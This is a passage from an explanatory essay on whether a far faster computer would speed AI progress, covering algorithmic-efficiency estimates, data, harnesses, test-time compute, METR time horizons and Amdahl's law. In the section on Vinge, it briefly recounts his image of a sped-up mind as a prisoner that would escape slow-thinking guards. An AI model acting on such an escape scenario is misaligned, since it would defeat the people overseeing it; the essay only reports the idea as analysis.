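The trend lines for individual score levels show the required compute falling by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. Nobody had improved the methods that much in a week, so xAI had probably used more compute than the score required. A critic suspected that a few such models accounted for the whole result. Scher recalculated without them and still got a median of 16-fold a year. The critic then withdrew that objection, but the wide spread is still a reason for caution.

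Unlike leaders, followers also know that a result is possible, and they can train on text generated by the leading model without counting the compute that produced it. Scher's figures also leave out inference compute, although some of recent models' higher scores come from reasoning for longer. The figures are useful for predicting how fast an ability will spread to developers with smaller budgets, but they probably overstate how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

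| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Compute's share of progress if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (with updated data) | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 2× to 50× | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All evidence, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 41% |
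| Scher, 2025 | Least compute to match an earlier score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× | Does not apply |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree much better, all between threefold and fourfold a year. They are the 2024 study's estimate, a guess by Dario Amodei, and a figure from *The Price of Progress* that excludes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the 2024 study measures the compute needed to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* measures the price of using one.

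Algorithmic efficiency has almost certainly grown quickly, but the evidence is too weak to show whether it has grown threefold or tenfold a year. Compute accounts for most of the progress at the threefold rate and less than half at the tenfold rate.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

If better methods were worth 22,000 times the compute, researchers should be able to identify them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of them individually made the model less than twice as efficient. Together, the improvements, including the transformer design itself, made it 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates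 for improvements it had not tested, the team could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

The team then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a loss that small models could reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extending the trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, gives these gains:

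- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7-fold from the better balance between model size and text that Chinchilla introduced
- 2.6-fold from everything else

Multiplied together, they come to about 3,360-fold. Counted in orders of magnitude, the first two account for 88 percent of it.

When the benefit of a new method grows with scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the method and compute. Suppose a method has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 on a small compute budget, and by 100 on a budget 1,000 times larger. A developer who adopts the method first gains a factor of 10 from it and then a factor of 10,000 from the larger budget. A developer who enlarges the budget first gains a factor of 1,000 from that and then a factor of 100 from the method. Both end up with 100,000 times the effective compute, but if gains are counted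 in factors of 10, the method gets 20 percent of the credit in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

The measured speed of progress also depends on which older model is used as the baseline. A modern transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent each year because developers train larger models. Its advantage over a slightly older transformer stays at about twofold, a yearly gain of zero. Measured efficiency can therefore rise steadily without any new inventions, as growing budgets increase the benefit of an old one.

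The size of these gains is much less certain than their growth with scale. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure extrapolates a trend by about five orders of magnitude. Better tuning might also have helped the larger LSTMs. Other estimates of the transformer's gain are lower. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a sevenfold gain, with a range from 3 to 46, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale.

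The trillionfold computer would outweigh all of these gains. It provides twelve orders of magnitude more computing power, while a decade of better pre-training methods was equivalent to about three and a half to four and a half. In principle, researchers with the methods of 2012 could have used it to overtake the models of 2023. This supports the strict reading, but it assumes that LSTMs would have kept improving over that whole range and that there was enough text to train them.

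It also assumes that the old methods would have worked at all on such a machine. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) that better model designs helped mainly by making it possible to use a large computer, rather than by saving compute. As models grew, training became unstable, memory ran out and computation became impossibly slow. Many of the important inventions removed these obstacles, and a count of compute saved leaves out that contribution.

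### How much of the gain comes from data

Patel and Han also tried to separate the effect of better models from that of better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of these, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Over that period, better data improved results as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times.

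The 2019 training text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders started with copies of much of the web and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress may therefore be better selection of training data.

The result may not hold for the largest models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected training text. A large model can also learn from lower-quality text, and a developer who filters too strictly has to train it on the remaining text more than once. Both kinds of improvement together came to only 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate. The two researchers suspect that their experiments were too small to show some of the gains.

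Finding better data also takes compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that many of the improvements look like something automated researchers could discover by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. This is the kind of search that the discovery reading describes.

### One model, two scores

A trained model's results can also depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to a task and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

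The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the difference in July using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much.

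Training compute was the same in both Astra tests, but the higher-scoring test used less computation during the games.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

At the maximum reasoning setting, the better harness cut the cost by a third. Failed games could distort that comparison, but ARC Prize also found that Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens with the better harness on the 167 combinations of game and setting it solved with both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with reasoning turned off in the better harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one.

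Here software clearly improved results without more compute, but the case is special because OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so the new harness partly removed a handicap. The model still mattered a great deal. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

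The case also shows how estimates based on benchmarks can be wrong. If developers test newer models with better harnesses, scores will rise for the same training compute, and researchers who fit a statistical model to those scores will attribute the increase to better training methods.

### Whether compute buys better algorithms

Developers use compute to find better methods, so the two causes of progress are not fully separate. The discovery reading depends on how well this search works. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas can work only at large scale, and a researcher with a small computer may discard them. Such ideas are a reason to think that compute is essential.

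Economists have a standard formula for production from two inputs that can partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace at which methods improve, K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of thinking researchers do. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to thinking, and Forethought, a research organization, sets it at 0.5. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is below zero, each input is a bottleneck for the other, so increasing one alone can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ.

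Forethought's example sets ρ at −0.2 and keeps compute fixed while the number of AI researchers grows without limit. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks toward zero, and the formula becomes:

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

An unlimited number of researchers with unlimited ability would therefore improve methods about 30 times as fast as today. They would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, although they would design better ones and stop the bad ones early.

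The discovery reading asks the reverse question, with the same researchers and unlimited compute. Because the two weights are equal, the formula gives the same answers:

| Increase in compute, with the same researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 10× | 2.8× |
| 1,000× | 10× |
| 1 million× | 24× |
| 1 trillion× | 31× |
| Unlimited | 32× |

Taken literally, the model implies that researchers who received the trillionfold computer would make a month's progress in a day and about 310 years' progress in ten years. About three quarters of the speedup would come from the first millionfold increase in compute. The two ceilings are equal only because of the value chosen for α, the weight on compute. If α were 0.4, unlimited researchers could raise the pace 98-fold and unlimited compute only 13-fold.

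The value of ρ matters even more. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. There would be no ceiling if ρ were zero. A study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4, and Forethought calculates that this would limit the pace to about six times today's.

Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and zero for AI research. The industrial estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over many orders of magnitude. Those estimates also cover only more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. People also reorganize their work over time to use whatever is plentiful, so the bottleneck is weaker in the long run.

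Some of these reasons carry over to plentiful compute. Researchers with a vast computer would have programs try thousands of variations instead of choosing their experiments carefully. In the extreme case, compute could replace the researchers' thinking, since Levin's search finds any program that a verifier can recognize. Researchers could also replace compute in principle, because an unlimited number of them could do a computer's arithmetic in their heads. Neither extreme is practical, but both show that the formula's hard ceilings cannot be exactly right.

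Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments of a given size on the same hardware, which would loosen the bottleneck. Skeptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms do not provide more of those. Forethought replies that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute.

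The findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken that reply. If most of the measured progress came from training transformers at ever larger scale, it could have continued even while the discovery of new methods slowed. Epoch AI makes a similar point about a "software intelligence explosion," in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without new hardware. Gains attributed to researchers in earlier models of it may have come from larger training runs. Ho gives about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, and an estimate from Forethought puts the chance of a similar jump without new hardware at 10 to 40 percent.

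Past progress provides a rough test of the discovery reading. If more compute readily led to better methods, the millionfold growth in training compute between 2014 and 2023 should have made methods improve much faster. Ho and colleagues looked for such an acceleration by comparing progress before and after several dates. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but the difference was usually small for the other dates, and the team found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup.

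New ideas may have become harder to find, which would hide the benefit of extra compute. The production formula leaves this out, so its forecast of 310 years of progress in ten years is probably far too high. The forecast of a month of progress in the first morning is doubtful for a different reason, since researchers would need time to think of enough experiments to use such a machine fully.

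## Whether more thinking time makes a mind more capable

### A thousand years of dog thoughts

Researchers could also use a much faster computer to give an existing mind more time to think. In 1993 Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take just under nine hours.

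Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", but thought it could still be dangerous. He compared it to a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for a year in about 32 seconds of the guards' time, and Vinge had little doubt that it would escape within a few years of its own time. He also guessed that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years. He used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that was better as well as faster, and found it hard to say what that would be like.

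In a 1998 discussion with Finney, Hanson and others, Vinge applied the distinction to uploads, copies of human brains running on computers. He wrote that faster uploads would seem superhuman to outsiders but would not become much greater within themselves.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual work people cannot do in practice. Bostrom thinks either kind could eventually lead to the other. That is plausible for a sped-up engineer, who could spend a thousand years designing a better mind, but not for a sped-up dog, which could not even start that work.

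Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that if a mind and its world speed up together, nobody inside notices. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes, which should lead to better decisions. But it also gets less new information per hour of its own thinking, so there may be a limit to how much the extra thought helps. Sandberg (2018) likewise warns that fast decisions may rest on little data. The limit is obvious in a simple game, since a program that already plays perfect tic-tac-toe would play no better on a faster chip.

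Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But he finds it hard to separate speed from intelligence completely, because some programs give better answers the longer they run. For example, extra speed raised chess programs' ratings for decades.

### The argument by premise

Vinge's comparison can support a claim about people as well as dogs, if one accepts three premises:

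1. Speeding up a mind gives it more of the same kind of thinking and nothing else.
2. No amount of a dog's kind of thinking leads to a human insight.
3. Some possible mind could have insights that are as far beyond a person's kind of thinking as ours are beyond a dog's.

If all three are true, there are insights that people could never reach by thinking faster or longer.

The claim about speed is true if nothing else about the mind changes. But in practice, people with more time also take notes, build tools and learn new methods, which dogs don't do.

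Few people dispute the claim about dogs, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh used a version of it against predictions of an intelligence explosion. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he argued that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Nobody can test this by experiment. Dogs have lived beside people for thousands of years without learning chess, but that is weak evidence about what a dog could learn in one very long life, because each dog dies after a decade or so and passes on little of what it learned.

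Most of the disagreement is about whether people have a ceiling of their own.

### Could an average person discover general relativity?

In *Genius dogs* (1997), Bostrom asked the Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of radical technology, whether a human brain would become superintelligent if someone sped it up enough, and whether a dog's would. The programmer Hal Finney replied in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997) that the list had debated a similar question in June 1996, when he argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought.

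Finney suggested testing this by giving an ordinary person unlimited time to solve hard problems from Mensa's intelligence tests. If people still failed after months, that would be good evidence of a ceiling on what extra thinking time can achieve. Success would prove much less, because solving a puzzle that takes a clever person minutes is far easier than devising a new theory of gravity.

Sandberg agreed with Finney. He thought that speed would let a mind solve more problems in a given time but would not improve its ability to find good solutions, so an uploaded dog would still have only a dog's abilities even if it lived for millennia.

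Robin Hanson had taken nearly the opposite view a year earlier. In *What is Intelligence?* (1996), he suggested that people's intelligence may depend mostly on what they know and how fast they think. If he is right, genius isn't a separate ability, and someone who knew what Einstein knew might reach the same results with enough time.

With enough time, an ordinary person could work out general relativity if it consists of many small insights, each within their ability, but extra time may not help if it requires a single large leap. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson argued that progress in AI showed the importance of many little insights that take years to accumulate. In the related thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, another participant answered that the essential insight of general relativity fits in two sentences and is "one very complex big insight".

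The history partly supports both sides. Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907, but he needed another eight years and a friend's help with the mathematics to finish the theory. The work took many steps, and time mattered, but this does not show that an average person could have taken every step.

### Twenty poodles and an infinitely fast computer

Bostrom made a more mischievous argument that speed could be enough. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computer program by hand, so a fast enough person could run a superintelligent one. He thought even dogs could do it. He imagined training twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to colored lights, then uploading them to an enormous computer. They would carry out the program's instructions one at a time, and the majority would outvote any dog that got bored and made a mistake.

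Yudkowsky replied that the program would be intelligent, not the dogs. Some arithmetic supports him. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations per second. A person doing one operation a second would need 32 million years to work through one second of a program running at that speed. A person who thought a million times faster would need 32 years, and would still not know what the program had worked out.

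Finney objected that Bostrom had assumed the hard part, writing the program. Bostrom admitted that the poodle example was silly but proposed a serious version. He thought a person of ordinary intelligence might be able to learn, in less than a week, how to program an arbitrarily powerful computer to become superintelligent. The right algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and a smart person might even discover it in an afternoon. He said nobody had discovered it because it would be far too inefficient to use. Exhaustive program search is an algorithm of this kind for problems with a clear test of success.

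Finney had asked the list about this in October 1996. He imagined a genie giving a typical programmer an infinitely fast computer with infinite memory, and asked how long it would take to write a superintelligent program. The few people who answered thought it would not take long, perhaps a few days. Finney was more skeptical because he could not say what the first program should be.

One possible use of an infinitely fast computer was to run Tierra, a simulated world in which programs compete and reproduce. The programmer could make it easier for small programs to reproduce, in the hope that a large one could spread only by doing something smart. Finney expected the resulting programs to be so tangled that they would take years to understand. They might even include minds as intelligent as ours, exchanging fragments of code without the programmer noticing. Someone would still have to recognize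 a useful result, which would be slow work however fast the computer was.

### What a universal reasoner could do

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that people have no fixed limit on what they can think. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, he reasons that the brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can run any program that its speed and memory allow, and technology can increase both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He therefore expects people and general AI systems to be capable of the same kinds of thought.

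On this view, a dog and a person differ in their software. An animal inherits a very sophisticated program that lets it cope with places it has never seen. A wolf chasing a rabbit may dodge trees in a pattern no wolf has met before, but any other wolf with the same program would dodge them the same way. People can also create new explanations. In Deutsch's example, telling a story about a wolf around a campfire takes less sophisticated programming than escaping from a wolf, but no animal can do it. He thinks an ape could have a fully human mind if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron.

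Deutsch and Vinge would therefore both expect the sped-up dog mind to fall short of human insight. They disagree about what lies beyond human intelligence, because Deutsch thinks a mind that can create explanations has already made the only jump in ability that matters.

Patel was not convinced. He described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle without having seen another cat do it, which looks like forming and testing a theory. If a cat can have limited creativity, he argued, so can a person. He also pointed out that 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could all invent the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, apart from people with serious brain damage, they could in principle if they acquired the necessary knowledge and culture. He compared them to a friend who would like to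 speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

This answer protects Deutsch's theory but makes it hard to test, because he can attribute any failure to missing knowledge or motivation. It also makes the theory much less significant in practice, because time alone doesn't turn a novice into a physicist if most of the work is learning the right way of thinking.

A critic in the discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objects that a universal computer needs infinite memory and must be completely reprogrammable, and that people meet neither condition. A limit on how much someone can hold in mind also limits which theories they can entertain.

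Notes and tools help a mind work around its limited memory. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan described paper as a way to extend the brain's memory and free it for criticism and new ideas. He also observed that companies build airliners that no one person fully understands. But he suspected that a modern processor's design might exceed a human's attention span even with plenty of paper.

The case for a universal reasoner is therefore strongest when limited to the claim that nobody has found a thought that people could never reach. That claim doesn't cover how long they would take, and Deutsch agrees that people could not solve some route-planning problems in the age of the universe. An insight that takes that long is out of reach in practice, as chess is for the dog.

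### Many tries at one problem

Researchers can keep a language model fixed and change only how long it thinks, an experiment that nobody can do with animals or people.

A language model can use the extra inference compute in two main ways. In longer reasoning, the model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers, so each step can build on earlier ones and correct them. In repeated sampling, the model attempts the problem from scratch many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a person or a program picks the best answer.

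The mathematics of repeated sampling is simple. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Tries | If p is 1% | If p is one in a million | If p is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 63% | 0 |

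A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries can become reliable if it gets enough of them, but more tries don't help if, like the dog, it cannot solve the problem at all.

A language model's p is seldom exactly zero, because the model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. But suppose a proof requires 100 particular tokens and the model gives each one a chance of one in a thousand. The chance of producing the whole proof is then one in 10^300. A trillion tries would raise that to one in 10^288, so in practice the model still can't find the proof.

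An average success rate can also be misleading about how much extra tries would help. A model that solves 1 percent of problems on its first try might have a 1 percent chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve the same 1 percent and never the rest. With 300 tries per problem, the first model would solve about 95 percent of the problems and the second would still solve 1 percent.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling helps models solve problems. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software bugs with one try and 56 percent with 250. The best systems of the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43 percent with a single try. On several tasks the share of problems solved kept rising up to 10,000 tries.

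The same experiments included a case close to Vinge's dog. A family of older models called Pythia solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 tries at each. If a model fails 10,000 independent times, its chance of solving that problem on any one try is probably below 0.03 percent, though not necessarily zero. The researchers suspected that Pythia's training had included too little code.

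Both programming tasks had tests that could show which answer was right. School mathematics problems also have known answers, but someone who wants help with a new problem doesn't know the answer. When the team let the models vote on the answer, or had another model score the candidates, the results stopped improving after a few hundred tries. The models were still producing more correct answers, but neither method could pick them out. Extra tries are therefore much more useful when a verifier can identify the right answer.

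*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines when letting a small model think longer works better than training a larger one. On problems that the small model sometimes solved, extra inference compute could make it better than a model 14 times its size for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, more thinking helped little, and training a larger model was the better use of compute. This fits the formula, since more tries help only where p is not close to zero.

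### Longer reasoning since o3

In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had made a large improvement over earlier models on ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle in this test, the player sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 had scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 percent in 2024. The o3 preview scored 75.7 percent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024.

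People often confuse two comparisons in these results. A new kind of model raised the score from 5 to 75.7 percent. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length and had shown it most of the public practice puzzles. Giving the same model 172 times as much compute then raised the score from 75.7 to 87.5 percent. That halved its failures but took about 57 million tokens per puzzle, enough text to fill more than 400 novels.

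Better models later made most of that extra thinking unnecessary. ARC Prize first put the cost of o3's cheaper setting at about $20 a puzzle. In 2026 it verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. More thinking had brought o3 close to that score.

Reasoning still matters for current models. With the standard harness, it nearly doubled GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

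More reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one, the model had to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant probabilities about their varieties. Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but were more likely to treat a simple question as a famous puzzle that it resembled. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem, so the results don't measure how common it is.

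Researchers also disagree about whether training a model to reason lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of tries. These results suggest that after training, the models needed fewer tries to solve problems they could already solve, but could no longer solve a few of them.

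In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The resulting model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible if short training mostly improves reliability and longer training can add new skills. Either way, the new skills came from changing the model, not from running the original for longer.

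### Equal budgets and METR's time horizon

Models given the same thinking budget can differ in what they solve, which suggests that thinking time is not all that matters. In September 2026, Epoch AI tried several models on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 math problems, with the same budget for each problem. One model solved two of them and the others solved none.

The result suggests the models differed in what they could solve, but the numbers are very small. A model with a 2-in-68 chance on every problem would solve none of them about 13 percent of the time. A score of zero also doesn't show that a larger budget would have been useless.

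METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures their reach on a wider range of tasks. It times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and then has a model try the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

The hours in a time horizon are the hours a person would need for the task, so the horizon doesn't directly measure how fast the model works. If two models succeed equally often, they have the same horizon even if one finishes a five-hour task in ten minutes and the other needs two days. Doubling the speed of the chips would leave the horizon unchanged unless the model used the time it saved to think more.

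METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, late 2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20 percent, so the horizon grew at least 70-fold between the two models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

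These horizons also make it possible to estimate what repeated tries could achieve. Toby Ord has suggested that METR's early results roughly fit a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. A task as long as the horizon then has a 50 percent chance of success, one twice as long has 25 percent, and one three times as long has 12.5 percent. If a verifier can recognize a success, the formula for repeated tries gives the longest task that the agent would complete half the time:

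| Tries at each task | Longest task, in multiples of the original horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 1 trillion | 40 |

On these assumptions, using the trillionfold computer to give GPT-4 a trillion tries at each task would extend its horizon from 3.5 minutes to about two hours and twenty minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon in a single try, even after METR's correction. A single try by Opus 4.5 can involve much more reasoning than one by GPT-4, so the difference isn't all due to training. Nobody has tested the simple model at anywhere near a trillion tries, and the true figure could be far higher or lower.

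Starting again from the beginning also wastes computing power. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right. If it can check only the final result, it will need ten billion tries on average. If it can check each step and save its progress, it will need an average of ten tries per step, or a hundred in all.

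## Why faster work need not produce more useful results

Suppose an agent can already do a job as well as a skilled person, and its owner moves it to a computer a hundred times faster. The agent then finishes its own part in a hundredth of the time. But the whole job may also require work in a laboratory or factory, or another person's reply, and the faster computer doesn't speed those up.

### Amdahl's law

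In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that a faster machine cannot speed up limits the gain for the whole. The rule that carries his name is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 days and an agent can do 80 days of the work 100 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster. On the imaginary computer, which is a trillion times faster, the project would still take 20 days. The project can therefore go at most 5 times faster, and speeding up the agent's work beyond the first hundredfold saves at most about 19 hours.

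| Share of the work that gets faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once the agent is fast, shortening the remaining work helps more than buying a better computer. If the project's owner could cut the 20 slow days to 10, the project would go 9.3 times faster, which no computer could achieve alone.

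The formula applies to one fixed job whose steps must be done in order. An agent waiting for an answer can start another project, so it might have a hundred under way at once. Each would still take at least 20 days, but total output could rise much more than fivefold. The owner would then need enough people and equipment for the slow parts of all hundred projects.

### The parts that stay slow

A clinic might want a program to schedule its nurses, and an agent might write the first version in a minute. The head nurse tries it on Thursday and finds that it ignores an unwritten rule about who covers for whom, which nobody had mentioned. A faster agent with the same misunderstanding would only have produced the wrong program sooner. The agent writes a second version in another minute, but it has to wait for the next staff meeting, and someone has to check the code before it is used with the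 payroll system. Most of the delay comes from people working out what they want and deciding whether they have it.

Physical work has its own delays. A company that wants to know whether a battery still holds its charge after five years has to wait five years or find a quicker test it trusts. It then has to build a factory to make the battery.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He was responding to an essay that suggested even humans could probably solve the hardest problems if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, or go from past nuclear experiments to working fusion in a day. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, his restatement of the argument in The Technium, adds that solving problems also takes data, experience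 and creativity.

Kelly is right that thinking cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, but it can find new results in old measurements. Johannes Kepler spent years working out the shape of Mars's orbit from observations that Tycho Brahe had already recorded. If Kepler had thought faster, he would have finished sooner, but Brahe's observations would still have taken decades because they depended on the planet's motion.

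### Faster computers for Intel's engineers

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, doubted that faster computers would speed up chip design much, even though engineers use computers to design the next ones. He imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that the next doubling of computing power would take them 17 months instead of 18. With computers from ten years in the past, he guessed it would take 19. He did not work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him.

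Amdahl's law shows what these guesses imply. At one doubling every 18 months, computers become about 100 times faster in ten years. If engineers using those faster computers would finish the next doubling only one month sooner, they must currently spend about 6 percent of their time waiting for computers. But if their computers became 100 times slower, the waiting would take 100 times as long, and the next doubling would take nearly ten years.

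A commenter raised much the same objection, arguing that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together, at a small cost relative to its income, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. His guesses are therefore consistent only if Intel can make up for slower computers by buying more of them. They also show that work can depend heavily on computers without benefiting much from faster ones.

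Yudkowsky contrasted this with a world in which the engineers themselves run as software on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. The doubling times add up to 36 months, so without a physical limit, computing speed would be infinite by then. Yudkowsky called the scenario wholly unrealistic. He had to assume that the engineers' robots, sensors and factories sped up along with their minds, which amounts to setting p to 100 percent.

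Even when chips improve, people have to find something worth doing with them. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold, but nobody was ten billion times happier. He argued that people value computing power only for what it brings them, such as better health, and that turning it into such benefits yields sharply diminishing returns.

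Felten's example shows that growth in computing power is a poor measure of how much people gain from it. Medical researchers may use a faster computer to find a promising drug, but patients benefit only if the drug works and they can get it. Still, expecting people to become ten billion times happier is an unfair standard, since a modest improvement in health can be worth a great deal.

### Replacing and choosing experiments

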